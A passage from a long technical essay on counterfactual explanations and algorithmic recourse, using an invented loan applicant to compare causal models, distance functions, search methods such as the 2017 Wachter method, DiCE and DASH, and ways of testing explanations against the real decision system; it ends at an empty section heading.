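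Karimi and colleagues prove that a person who makes the changes shown in a counterfactual input will in general end up with that input only if no other feature depends on the ones she changes. If other features do depend on them, she would have to keep those features from changing, which may be difficult or impossible.

Their method matches each action to one variable. They leave actions that change several at once, such as taking a better-paid job, to later work (the term for these is "fat-hand" interventions). In the invented loan, adding the job itself to the structural model deals with the difficulty:

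- Job = current or new
- Income = 30 if the job is current, or the new salary if it is new
- Years = 1 if the job is current, or 0 if it is new

The action is now a change of job, which changes both her income and her years in the job. Her score reaches 0.8 at a new salary of £52,500, but above £60,000 she is refused under the rule about high incomes in new jobs. Changing jobs just before applying would therefore have got her the loan only if the new job had paid between £52,500 and £60,000.

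### Naming what must be left alone

Even correct causal advice can fail if the applicant does not know what it relies on. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) supposes that the lender tells the applicant with $25,000 in savings that a salary of $85,000 would have been enough. She could conclude that her savings do not matter and spend some of them, and the lender would then refuse her even at $85,000.

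Beckers therefore defines a counterfactual explanation as naming two sets of variables besides the ones that change. The "witness", W, contains variables that must be held at their actual values, which is itself an intervention. The "network", N, contains variables that carry the effect of the change through to the decision. These must be safeguarded from intervention, so that they remain free to respond to their causes.

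In slightly simplified form, his definition is that "X = x rather than X = x′" is a counterfactual explanation of decision y, relative to W = w and N, if:

- X = x and W = w are the actual values, and together they are sufficient for y so long as nobody interferes with N; and
- X = x′ and W = w are together sufficient for a different decision, on the same condition.

"Sufficient" means that the decision results no matter what values the remaining variables take. In the example, a salary of $75,000 rather than $85,000 explains the refusal, provided that the initial deposit stays at $2,500 and nobody interferes with savings. (The initial deposit replaces U.) An applicant given this full explanation knows that she must keep saving as before.

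The 2017 template holds every other variable fixed, which corresponds to a witness that contains them all. Writers on causation usually leave the witness empty, so every other variable can respond to the change. Beckers proves that the two readings coincide if no input causes any other. Software that treats inputs as independent therefore cannot show its users that there are two readings to choose between.

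The definition distinguishes two explanations of the invented refusal. "An income of £30,000 rather than £50,000" explains it if the witness includes debt, missed payments and the single year in the job. "Her current job rather than a new one at £52,500" explains it if the witness includes only debt and missed payments, and the network includes income and years in the job. A new job at £50,000 fails the second condition, because she would still have been refused. Choosing the variables for the witness and the network requires a causal model, and Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a deterministic one.

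### When the causal model is wrong

A lender knows its own formula but not the equations that link its applicants' salaries, savings and spending. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that when an action changes features that others depend on, nobody can in general guarantee that it will succeed without knowing the true equations. More data, even from randomised experiments, does not make that guarantee possible.

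Plečko and colleagues give an example of why. Before taking a certain action, a person has a score of *u*, which varies from person to person and is distributed symmetrically around zero. A score of 1 is enough for approval. The action changes the score to 1 + *u* in one model and to 1 − *u* in the other. Because of the symmetry, people who take the action have the same distribution of scores in both models, so an experiment that compares groups cannot distinguish them. But for someone whose score is now 0.5, the action leads to a score of 1.5 and approval in the first model, and a score of 0.5 and refusal in the second.

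Recommendations based on a wrong causal model can fail often. Karimi, von Kügelgen and their co-authors simulated loan applications with seven linked features, so that they knew the true equations, and then recommended actions using equations estimated from the data. When they assumed that the links between features were linear, though some were not, only 19% of the recommended actions led to approval by a lender using logistic regression. A more flexible estimate of the equations raised this to 41%. With the same linear assumption, 80% of the actions succeeded when the lender used a neural network and 94% when it used a random forest. These figures come from a simulation and do not measure how often real advice fails, but they show that the harm from the same causal error depends heavily on the lender's model.

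Karimi and colleagues propose two remedies. One averages over many equations that fit the data and recommends an action only if the confidence that it will succeed is high enough. In the logistic-regression simulation, this raised the success rate to 100%, with an average action cost of 18.0, compared with 15.8 using the true equations. The other estimates an action's average effect on people who resemble the applicant, without assuming any form for the equations. Its success rate was 93% or 94%, with an average cost of about 22 to 24. Both still require someone to draw the causal graph, the diagram of which features affect which, and to assume that no hidden factor affects several features.

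More recent work still requires causal knowledge. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) studies how recommended actions change both applicants' features and the outcomes a lender is trying to predict. It assumes the structural model is known and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future research.

Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim question a different assumption, that the person who reapplies is in the same hidden circumstances as before. They describe a student who fails an exam, attends office hours as advised and retakes it two weeks later. Her ability is the same, but her sleep and stress may have changed. In one version, she scored 0, needed 1 to pass, and office hours add exactly 1. She would have passed if every hidden condition had been the same. But because her sleep and stress can vary between exams, her chance of passing the second one is one half.

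Even with a perfect causal model, "If you had gone to office hours, you would have passed" can be true while the forecast "If you go to office hours, you will pass" is still uncertain, because we can hold the student's sleep and stress fixed only in the first.

To estimate the forecast, Plečko and colleagues combine ordinary observational data with what they call recourse data, which are records of the same people before and after they acted. With observational data alone, they must assume that the changeable conditions follow the same distribution after the action as before it, which fails if, for example, students are more stressed at a second attempt. They must also assume a formula for how closely a person's results before and after are related. Recourse data let them estimate the strength of that relationship and test whether the formula fits. If it does not, they learn the effects directly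 from the paired records. They also have a method for cases where the distribution of conditions has changed, and it has a theoretical guarantee when the relationships are linear.

Paired records could also distinguish the two models with the score *u*, if *u* persists to some extent between occasions. People with high scores would tend to keep them in one model and lose them in the other. A lender with many repeat applicants already has something close to such records, but they cover only people who chose to reapply, who may differ from those who gave up.

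### Race and other social categories

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart object that some antecedents cannot be varied on their own at all. One of their examples is "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." To evaluate it in the usual way, a designer imagines Nora with a different race and everything else about her the same. They argue that the main views of what race is leave little room for this:

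- Racial sceptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change.
- Social constructivists hold that history, political power and social hierarchy created racial categories. Nora's race is then not a trait that one could remove while leaving the rest of her life intact.
- Biological essentialists treat race as a set of inherited physical traits. Their view would allow the change, but Kasirzadeh and Smart reject it as scientifically outdated.

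Kasirzadeh and Smart also criticise the vagueness of similarity, which adds to the difficulty. A causal model is not neutral either, because someone has to choose its variables and arrows, and one variable can depend on another in one model but not in the next. They call this a "view from somewhere". They want designers to answer questions such as what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and whether the verdict stays the same when they switch from similarity to causal modelling.

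Matt Kusner and colleagues, who proposed a causal test of whether an algorithm treats people fairly, reply that an experimenter can intervene on one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. The experimenter could give employers identical CVs under different names. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people also disagree about what perceived race is, so a designer still has to specify it.

The objection is strongest against the policy of letting dependent features change too, because nobody can say which parts of Nora's life would have been different if her race had been. It is much weaker against a claim about a column of data. When Wachter and colleagues altered the race variable in their law-school network, they learned that the network's predictions responded to that variable, which is true whatever race is. This did not show what would have happened to the students if they had been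 white, although the phrase "if you had been white" in a letter suggests that it did.

### A contract for the loan

*Counterfactuals Without Worlds*, a 2026 paper, argues that many counterfactual explanations are "not false so much as under-specified". They may omit the range of alternatives considered, hold causally dependent features fixed, or offer recourse without regard to the person and institution it is meant for. The paper proposes a "counterfactual contract" with six fields and argues that each is a separate requirement. The table fills in the contract for two letters to the invented applicant, one explaining the refusal and one advising her.

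| Field | Explaining the refusal | Advising on the next application |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Approval instead of refusal for the application she made | Approval instead of refusal for an application within the next year |
| Space of alternatives | Her stored application with an income of £50,000 | Applications from her current job or from one new job |
| Causal commitments | Changing the income field changes no other input | A move resets years to zero; debt and missed payments stay the same |
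| Admissible actions | None, since the letter recommends nothing | Moving to a new job, or staying and getting a rise |
| Stability of the rule | The decision system as it was on the day | The same formula, threshold and income rule when she reapplies |
| Who answers to whom | The lender answers to her for a claim about its own past conduct | The lender tells her whether it will honour the terms if she meets them |

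The first letter can now read: "If your income had been £50,000 and everything else in your application had stayed the same, we would have approved it." The lender can check this by running its own system.

The advice has to be longer because the income she needs depends on what she does and when. If she moves and reapplies at once, she will need between £52,500 and £60,000. If she moves and waits a year, she will have one year in the new job and will need between £50,000 and £60,000. If she stays for another year, she will have two years in her current job, the rule about high incomes will no longer apply to her, and she will need at least £47,500.

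The completed fields help identify why advice failed, though completing them does not make the advice true. Suppose she moves to a job that pays £53,000 and reapplies at once, expecting a score of 0.82. If she has borrowed £5,000 to relocate, her score is 0.57 and the lender refuses her. In this case, the contract's assumption that moving would leave her debt unchanged was wrong. If she has borrowed nothing but the lender has raised its threshold to 0.9, it also refuses her, even though every causal commitment was correct. The lender could have prevented the second refusal by promising to keep the old threshold for her, but it could only have asked her about the relocation loan.

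## Searching for a counterfactual

With the invented formula, a clerk can find the £50,000 in the lender's letter by division, since the applicant's score is 0.8 short and each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.04. A trained model may have thousands of inputs, and its score may rise and then fall as one of them increases, so a program has to search for input values that change the output. Many sets of values would do this, so the program has to choose one. For example, the lender would also have approved the applicant at £40,000 with five years in the job.

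### The 2017 method

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its weights until its outputs fit known data. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. They look for the input *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the factual input, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered input, *y*′ is the desired score and *d* is the distance function. The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises moving away from the factual input. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. The program solves for *x*′, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to *y*′.

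For the distance they suggest adding up the absolute changes to the features (the L1, or Manhattan, distance), after dividing each change by that feature's median absolute deviation, or MAD:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

A feature's MAD over a set of people is the median of their distances from the feature's median value. A feature that varies widely has a large MAD, so a given change to it counts for less. A few extreme values can inflate a standard deviation but hardly affect a MAD.

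Suppose the MADs among the lender's past applicants are 12 for income (in thousands of pounds), 5 for debt, 3 for years in the job and 0.5 for missed payments. The three single changes that would have got the applicant her loan then have these distances:

- Income of £50,000: 20 / 12 = 1.67
- No missed payment: 1 / 0.5 = 2.0
- Nine years in the job: 8 / 3 = 2.67

No combination of changes is closer than raising income to £50,000. A one-MAD change in income raises the score by 0.48, compared with 0.40 for missed payments, 0.30 for years and 0.25 for debt. A total distance of *D* therefore adds at most 0.48*D*, so gaining 0.8 takes a distance of at least 1.67.

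The next table gives the input that minimises the whole objective for each of four values of λ, with a desired score of 0.8. Only income changes.

| λ | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £30,000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | £47,400 | 0.696 |
| 100 | £49,740 | 0.790 |
| 1,000 | £49,974 | 0.799 |

When λ is 1, any rise in income adds more to the distance term than it takes off the first term, so the minimum is the original application. As λ grows, the shortfall in the score shrinks to about 1.04/λ but never reaches zero. A lender that sent out the figure in the last row would be giving an invalid counterfactual, because the score would be 0.001 below the threshold. The program has to aim slightly past the threshold, or round the income up, and then query the model to check the result. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that minimising a penalty does not guarantee that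 the result meets the condition the penalty is meant to enforce.

Wachter and colleagues minimize the objective with ADAM, a standard training routine that repeatedly follows the slope downhill. It can stop at a local minimum, where every small step increases the objective although a better input lies further away. They therefore start from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

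Following a slope also works only for the parts of a system that have one. The lender's rule about high incomes in new jobs returns yes or no, so it has no slope. The lender would have to search with the formula alone, then test the result on the full system.

### Three distances in the law-school test

Wachter and colleagues trained a network with 941 weights and two hidden layers of 20 units on law students' records. A score of 0 represented the average grade, and they searched for counterfactuals with that score using three distance functions. The table shows the results for one white student, who had a grade-point average (GPA) of 2.7, an entrance-exam score of 18.3 and a predicted score of −0.57. In the data, white is coded as 0 and black as 1.

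| Distance function | Result when race can take any value | Result when race must be 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | GPA 2.9, exam 18.4, race −1.0 | GPA 8.4, exam 20.6, race 0 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | GPA 2.8, exam 28.1, race −0.4 | GPA 2.9, exam 34.1, race 0 |
| Absolute changes, divided by MAD | GPA 2.7, exam 35.8, race 0.1 | GPA 2.7, exam 34.9, race 0 |

A race of −1.0 is meaningless, as are the values of 0.3 and 0.9 that the search gave two other students. Capping race between 0 and 1 would rule out −1.0 but still allow the fractions. Wachter and colleagues ran the search twice, once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. This method needs only two runs for one yes-or-no feature, but it would need 1,024 for ten.

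Once the race values were corrected, the unscaled distance produced absurd GPAs of 8.4 for this student and −1.6 for another. GPAs cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a drastic change in GPA adds little to the distance. Scaling by the standard deviation brought the GPAs back to normal values. Only the distance based on MADs left GPA unchanged, so the explanation fit in one sentence: with an exam score of 34.9, the student would have had an average predicted grade.

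Squaring makes several small changes add up to a shorter distance than one large change of the same total size. If the lender divided each change by the feature's MAD and then squared it, the closest input for the loan applicant would have an income of about £38,500, a debt of £8,200, 2.3 years in the job and 0.7 of a missed payment. Spreading a change over several features doesn't shorten the L1 distance in this way, so most features stay as they were.

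In the last row of the table, the repaired result is closer to the student's record than the unrepaired one on both exam score and race. The unrestricted search could also have returned the repaired result, but apparently failed to find it.

Wachter and colleagues' second argument for the L1 distance concerns errors in the data. If errors in different features are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, the probability of a set of errors falls exponentially with the sum of their scaled sizes. The changes that produce the closest counterfactual under the L1 distance are then the most probable set of errors that would account for the decision.

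They also trained a similar network on eight medical measurements to predict diabetes risk among women of Pima heritage, and asked what would have given each woman a risk of 0.5. With the MAD-based distance, and with every value kept within the range in the training data, they got short answers. For one woman, an insulin reading of 154.3 would have given a risk of 0.51. Another answer changed both glucose and insulin.

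### Removing evidence until the decision changes

The earlier method by Martens and Provost, which deletes words from a document until its classification changes, follows no slope. Fernández-Loría and colleagues extend it to other data by giving each feature a stand-in value in advance, such as zero for a word or the average for an income. Their program works as follows:

1. Replace each feature with its stand-in, one at a time, and record the score.
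2. Take the set of replacements that has moved the score furthest towards the other decision, and run the decision system on it.
3. If the decision changes, test every smaller set within it, and record the smallest one that still changes the decision.
4. If the decision stays the same, add one more feature to the set in every possible way, and go back to step 2.

The program stops after a fixed number of rounds, 30 by default. It never extends a set that already contains a recorded explanation. A user can assign a penalty to each feature, and the program then looks for the largest change in score relative to the penalty. Giving the patient's sex an infinite penalty, for example, prevents the program from explaining a heart-attack warning by saying that the patient is male.

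Suppose the lender's stand-ins are an income of £40,000, a debt of £8,000, five years in the job and no missed payments. Replacing the missed payment alone brings the score to 0.8. Replacing either income or years in the job alone brings it only to 0.4, but replacing both brings it to 0.8. The refusal therefore has two explanations: the missed payment, or the low income and short time in the job together. If the stand-in income were £50,000, income would be an explanation by itself.

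Each recorded set is certain to change the decision, and no smaller part of it is enough. The program is not guaranteed to find every such set, or the smallest one. It requires only a score to guide the search and a system it can run, so it can handle thresholds, rules and several models at once.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues show how much an explanation depends on the stand-in values. They used real loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, and a simulated system that refused anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. When the stand-ins were averages, one explanation for a refusal was that the loan was $16,122 larger than average. They then used stand-ins predicted from the records of similar applicants whom the system approved. By that comparison the loan was not unusually large, and the only remaining explanation was that the applicant's income was $32,568 below the predicted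 value.

### Comparison with importance weights

Fernández-Loría and colleagues compare their explanations with weights from SHAP. In their toy calculation, the input with the largest weight had no effect on the decision. Computing the weights for the decision instead of the score fixes that case, but they show that other problems remain. With three inputs, SHAP gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for three different scoring rules. Under the first rule, the decision changes only if both A₁ and A₂ become zero. Under the second, changing either of them is enough. Under the third, changing A₃ alone is enough, even though its weight is zero.

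The same ambiguity appeared in the Lending Club data. For one refused applicant, either a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough for approval. When the researchers made the system stricter by lowering its risk threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both. The counterfactual explanations changed accordingly, but SHAP gave each feature a weight of 0.5 in both cases.

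They also built a simulated advertising system that used 10,822 Facebook pages to find users over 50. It targeted a 34-year-old man, and they ran SHAP five times to find the three pages that contributed most to that decision. Because SHAP relies on random sampling when there are many features, the list changed from run to run, and only Paul McCartney's page appeared in all five. Getting a stable list took eight times as many samples and raised the time per run from 3 to 21 seconds. The evidence-removal program found explanations in a tenth of a second, each naming a single page without which the system would not have targeted him.

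This is strong evidence against using importance weights to say what would change a decision. It is weaker evidence about speed, because finding one sufficient set is easier than weighing every feature. Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that the designers of importance weights did not intend them to explain decisions.

### Proving that nothing is closer

For the lender's formula, a line of arithmetic proved that no valid input is closer than an income of £50,000. Exact search methods provide the same kind of proof for complicated models.

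Many neural networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we know which units are passing numbers on, the network is as simple as the lender's formula. An integer program uses a yes-or-no variable to record this for each unit, and a solver searches the combinations, discarding whole groups that cannot contain a closer input than the best found so far. A logic solver instead checks whether any permitted input within a given distance changes the output. Repeating the check with different distances narrows down the smallest one that works.

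These proofs take time. Pal and colleagues gave a commercial solver 60 seconds per case on networks with 64 units in each layer. With the L1 distance, it proved which input was closest in 94.5% of cases for networks two layers deep, 46.8% for four layers and 31.5% for eight. Exact search can also prove that no permitted change would alter the output, as it did for four combinations of a person and a network. When a heuristic, which is faster but lacks such guarantees, finds nothing, such a change may still exist.

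Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, are easier. Each tree tests conditions such as whether income is above £42,000, so only the intervals between such cut-offs matter. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) reports integer programs that find provably closest counterfactuals within seconds, even for large ensembles. In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna and Emine (2026) compare integer programming with two other exact approaches on ten datasets. They argue that proving a counterfactual is the closest matters for fairness as well as accuracy, since a heuristic's errors can be uneven. One applicant might learn the smallest rise in income that would have been enough, while another gets a figure far above what she needed.

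Exact search also makes it easy for a lender to include rules. A rule such as "income above £60,000 and less than two years in the job" is already a logical condition, so a solver can treat it as part of the system.

### Several answers, and answers near real people

DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, looks for a set of counterfactuals. Like the 2017 objective, its objective includes penalties for missing the target and for distance, but it adds a term that rewards differences among the answers. For the loan applicant, a good set would contain the income of £50,000, the clean payment record and the nine years in the job. The method does not guarantee that even one of the answers is valid.

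Another group of methods tries to keep the counterfactuals realistic, because the closest valid input may describe a person who could not exist. Wachter and colleagues compare the problem to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Such images seem to lie just outside the range of real ones.

NICE finds the nearest real record in the training data that has the desired outcome, then copies its values into the factual input one at a time. Suppose the lender's nearest approved applicant earned £44,000, owed £6,000, had been in the job for five years and had missed one payment. Copying the income gives a score of 0.56, and also copying the years in the job gives 0.96. The letter would then mention an income of £44,000 and five years in the job, at a distance of 2.5 instead of 1.67. If no partial copy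 is accepted, the program can copy the whole record, which the model is known to accept.

Other methods fit a second model to the data and use it to steer the search away from unlikely inputs. PPCEF uses a model that estimates how probable each input is, and CCHVAE uses one that generates realistic inputs. Parmentier and Vidal add isolation forests, a technique for detecting outliers, to their integer programs, so they can require a realistic answer and still prove that it is the closest one. But Altmeyer (2026) warns in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI* that a narrow focus on realism can lead people to trust an untrustworthy model.

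### What the 2026 comparisons favour

Pal and colleagues tested ten heuristics on four datasets about income, credit and reoffending, using networks from 2 to 32 layers deep and three distance functions, for 9,000 cases in all. They counted an answer as valid only if it also respected limits on what could change, such as a fixed age. The table shows six of the heuristics, and "close" means a valid answer within 5% of the smallest distance that any of the ten found.

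| Method | Valid | Close | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.061 s |
| PGD-bisect | 93.6% | 41.1% | 0.298 s |
| 2017 method | 93.0% | 37.5% | 1.583 s |
| NICE | 98.9% | 14.6% | 0.023 s |
| DiCE | 94.5% | 8.0% | 0.001 s |
| Growing Spheres | 74.1% | 8.0% | 0.014 s |

DASH is their own method. It tries changes to single features and changes along the slope, keeping up to 16 promising inputs in each of ten rounds. It then moves the best valid input as far back towards the facts as it can, and checks every answer before returning it. PGD-bisect adapts a technique for attacking classifiers, and Growing Spheres samples inputs at increasing distances until one changes the output.

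Inventors rarely publish a test that their own method loses, and Pal and colleagues also wrote their own versions of all the rival methods. The exact solver provides a more independent check. In the 1,071 cases where it proved the smallest L1 distance, DASH came within 5% of that distance 99.0% of the time and the 2017 method 76.8% of the time. The 2017 method's worst valid answer was 87 times further away than necessary. These cases come from the shallower networks, so they are weak evidence about the deepest ones. The ranking also depends on the data. For images of handwritten digits, an attack method called FAB found close answers in 97% to 99% of cases, and DASH in 45% to 61%.

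Only 33.1% of the same attack method's answers were valid on the tables of personal data. It usually changed the output, but by altering features that had to stay fixed or by producing impossible categories. A high rate of changed outputs is therefore a poor guide to how many explanations will be usable. The test also doesn't score variety, which DiCE's extra term is meant to increase.

Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best overall. PPCEF and CCHVAE combined near-perfect validity with realistic answers. The 2017 method and CADEX, which also looks for small changes, gave answers that were closer but less typical of the data. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features. Of the methods they compared for individual decisions, CCHVAE was the fastest, averaging 11.7 seconds, and CEGP was the slowest, averaging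 474.4 seconds. AReS, which looks for one change to suit everybody, succeeded for only 17% of people in the Adult income data.

The 2017 method does worse on time series, such as sensor readings. *IMFACT* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that the 2017 method found valid counterfactuals for 58% of cases in one dataset and 30% in another, while the rival method found them for 100% in both.

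On this evidence, a lender that uses tree ensembles or a small network should use an exact search method. For a deep network, DASH is the best supported method for finding a close counterfactual, though so far only its inventors have tested it. NICE is faster and nearly as reliable at finding a valid counterfactual, but its counterfactuals are usually further from the applicant's actual data.

### The distance function selects the reason

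Even with a perfect search, which counterfactual is closest depends on the distance function. With an income MAD of 12, the applicant's letter is about income. Suppose the lender instead calculates the MADs from applicants at her local branch, whose incomes vary less. The income MAD is now 8, and the others are unchanged. The distance to £50,000 becomes 20 / 8 = 2.5, while removing the missed payment still has a distance of 2.0, so the letter is about the missed payment.

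The applicant, the formula and the threshold are all unchanged, and an exact solver would certify each answer as the closest. The answer changes at an income MAD of 10. If the missed payment is a clerical error, whether the letter reveals the error depends on the spread of other people's incomes. Wachter and colleagues call their distance a sensible first choice that users should refine for the subject and the task, which leaves the lender to justify the distance it uses.

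The formula also doesn't work when a MAD is zero, which happens whenever more than half of the people share the same value. Suppose 70% of past applicants had missed no payments and the rest had missed one. The median is zero, and because most people are exactly at the median, the MAD is zero too. Removing the applicant's missed payment then means dividing 1 by 0. Even if only income changes, to £50,000, the distance is undefined, because the formula still divides the zero change in missed payments by 0. Yes-or-no features almost always have this problem, because their MAD is zero unless the two values are equally common.

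A programmer has to patch the formula, and the choice of patch can determine which reason the applicant is given. If the program treats any change to such a feature as infinitely distant, no applicant will receive a letter about a missed payment, however heavily it counted against her. If it divides by 1 instead, removing the missed payment has a distance of 1.0, and the letter is about the missed payment whether the income MAD is 12 or 8. If it divides by the standard deviation, 0.46 here, the distance is 2.18, and the letter is about income when the income MAD is 12 and about the missed payment when it is 8.

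## Testing the statement against the system that decided

Whichever distance function the lender uses, the search produces only a candidate explanation. Before telling the applicant that £50,000 would have been enough, the lender has to check that the system that refused her would have approved the altered application. Running the altered application through that system once is the easiest check, but it misses several kinds of error.

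### The real model, not an imitation

Some programs search a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the real one, instead of the real model itself. This can help when the real model is built from decision trees, which have no slope for a search to follow, or when an outside auditor may have only a limited number of queries. LIME, a popular tool, fits a linear formula to the real model's outputs for inputs near the factual one.

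Suppose a surrogate for the lender's formula has the right weights except that it gives income 0.05 instead of 0.04. The surrogate scores the applicant's own data at 0.3, and she falls short under both models. At an income of £40,000 the surrogate's score is exactly 0.8, so the search returns £40,000. The real score at that income is 0.4. One query to the real model at £40,000 would expose the mistake, while comparing the two models' decisions on her original application would not.

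Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured how often this happens with ROAR, a method designed to place counterfactuals some margin past the surrogate's boundary. They applied it to LIME surrogates of small neural networks. Despite this margin, the real network accepted only 72.8% of the counterfactuals on wine-quality data, compared with 99.7% on breast-cancer data, 97.3% on diabetes data and 93.0% on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit.

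A surrogate can also err in the other direction. With an income weight of 0.03, the search would return about £66,700. The real model gives that application a score of 1.47, so the counterfactual input is valid, but the lender would have refused it.

### The whole decision system

The lender's rule about high incomes in new jobs blocks an application with an income of £66,700, just as it blocks one with £65,000. The only way to catch this error is to run the altered application through the whole decision system, with the same data preparation, model, threshold and rules as a real application.

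*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) makes it a principle to analyse a program's code as it runs, including the steps before and after any machine-learning model. In one of its case studies, a decision tree classifies a patient's health risk. The tree itself is correct, but the surrounding program uses it wrongly and puts the patient in the wrong risk class, an error that querying only the tree would not reveal.

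Even rounding can change the decision. Most software stores decimals in binary and rounds them very slightly. If a program adds up the lender's formula in the order it is written, using standard double-precision numbers, the applicant's score without the missed payment comes to 0.7999999999999999. This is below 0.8, so the program would refuse her. The invented lender calculates exactly, so its letter about the missed payment is true, but an engineer at a real lender would have to run the actual code to check such a letter.

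The run must also use the system as it was on the day of the decision, which is why Wachter and colleagues suggest archiving the model. Archiving the model alone is not enough if the rules or data feeds have since changed.

Running the software can't test a step that a person carries out. If an official at the lender makes the final decision, the lender could test that step by mixing altered applications in with real ones, without telling the official which are which. A handful of trials would show roughly how often the official departs from the software's recommendation, but not what he would have done with this applicant's file.

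### The figure in the letter

People prefer round numbers, but rounding can make a valid counterfactual invalid. Another applicant, who owes £10,300 and is otherwise identical to the first, would have needed an income of £50,375. Rounded to the nearest thousand, that becomes £50,000, but at that income her score is 0.785 and the lender refuses.

Rounding up to £51,000 solves the problem here, but it isn't safe in general, because a rule with an upper limit can exclude the higher figure. The lender should therefore round first and then run the system on the exact values that will appear in the letter. If the letter mentions two changes, both rounded values have to go into the same run.

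### Sampling a range

If a letter gives a range, such as "between £50,000 and £60,000, with everything else in your application unchanged", most readers will take it to cover every income in the range, so testing it requires running the system more than once. The lender can draw incomes at random from the range and run the system on each.

If the system would refuse a share *p* of the variants, the probability that it approves all of *n* random variants is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 4.9%. So if the system approves all of 300 random variants, the lender can say with 95% confidence that it would refuse less than about 1% of the variants. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 approvals with no refusals.

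The result depends on how the lender draws the variants. Suppose the lender tests the false letter, "at least £50,000", by drawing from the incomes of past applicants who earned that much, and only one in 200 of those applicants earned more than £60,000. There is then a 22% chance that all 300 draws pass. If the lender instead draws incomes evenly between £50,000 and £150,000, nine in ten draws fail, and it will almost certainly see a failure within the first few.

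An engineer who knows the rules can improve the test by also trying both ends of the range and the values on either side of every known cut-off. In the example, a single run at £60,001 is more useful than hundreds of random ones. Random sampling is still useful for finding exceptions that nobody knew about.

If every sampled income is approved, that supports the claim that nearly every income in the range would have been approved. This may be good enough for someone who wants a target to save towards. But it can't show that every income would have been approved, and an applicant whose true income is one of the few that would have been refused would draw the wrong conclusion about her own case.

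### Proving a range

The invented lender can prove its range in one line, because the score only goes up as income rises and the rule about new jobs applies only above £60,000.

Judson and colleagues built a tool, soid, that produces such proofs for computer programs. It works in three steps:

1. A technique called symbolic execution runs the program with symbols in place of numbers and records which conditions lead to which outcome. This turns the program into a logical formula.
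2. An investigator starts from the logged facts, for example "income = 30" and "debt = 10", and replaces one or more of them with another value or a range, such as "income is between 50 and 60".
3. A solver, which is a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a formula, answers the investigator's query.

The tool handles two kinds of counterfactual query. A "would" query tests whether the outcome follows for every permitted value, and a "might" query tests whether it follows for at least one. If the investigator enters "at least £50,000" for the applicant, the "might" query returns yes but the "would" query returns no, and the solver can supply a counterexample, such as £65,000. An engineer can then trace that counterexample to the rule that caused it.

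Their main example is a collision between two cars. A self-driving car without right of way saw another car signalling a right turn and entered the intersection. The other car drove straight on, and they crashed. The self-driving car's behaviour fits three descriptions: it was driving reasonably, it was impatient and ignored the risk, or its program looked for chances to crash into others. Two queries are enough to tell these apart:

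| Kind of driving | Might a different signal have led it to stay put? | If it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Seeking a crash | No | Yes |

A car that seeks crashes would wait in order to lure the other car into its path. If the answer to the first query is yes, the investigator can stop, because only reasonable driving fits that answer. If it is no, two descriptions remain, and the investigator can use the second query to decide between them.

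Judson and colleagues acknowledge that proof takes much more computation than testing, which limits the size of the programs it can handle. Solvers that search for the closest counterfactual have the same difficulty with deep neural networks. A sensible lender would sample first, because a single failure disproves the statement with little computation. It would try for a proof only if the sample contained no failures and it needed to use the word "every" in the letter.

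### A requirement on the whole system

The tests so far each check one statement about one person. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* describes how to check that everyone a system refuses will have a true counterfactual. It expresses this requirement as a logical formula, and an algorithm can check whether the system satisfies it.

One such requirement is "internal counterfactual explainability". It holds if every applicant who does not get an offer knows that she would have got one had she applied with certain other attributes. It is called "internal" because these attributes are limited to things the applicant herself chooses or brings.

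The paper's example is a toy hiring system. In each round the recruiter picks a job (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender, and an applicant gets an offer if she matches both. One version reveals the recruiter's preferences after the decision, and the other keeps them hidden. Suppose a woman applies for the IT job when the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. In the first version she learns that applying for sales would have got her the offer, while in the second she knows only that she should have done something differently. Both versions make the same decisions, but only the first satisfies the requirement.

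Passing the requirement means that applicants can know the reason for a decision, whether or not that reason is acceptable. In the example, a man whom the recruiter rejected for his gender would learn that a woman would have got the offer, so the system would pass.

The paper proves that an algorithm can always decide whether such a requirement holds for any system with a finite number of states, though the algorithm could be very slow for a system as large as a bank's. The counterfactual in the formula is weak. It is true if the outcome occurs in at least one of the closest situations, so it is closer to "might have got the offer" than to "would have got the offer". A lender that wanted to promise the second would need a stricter formula.

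### False when made, or out of date

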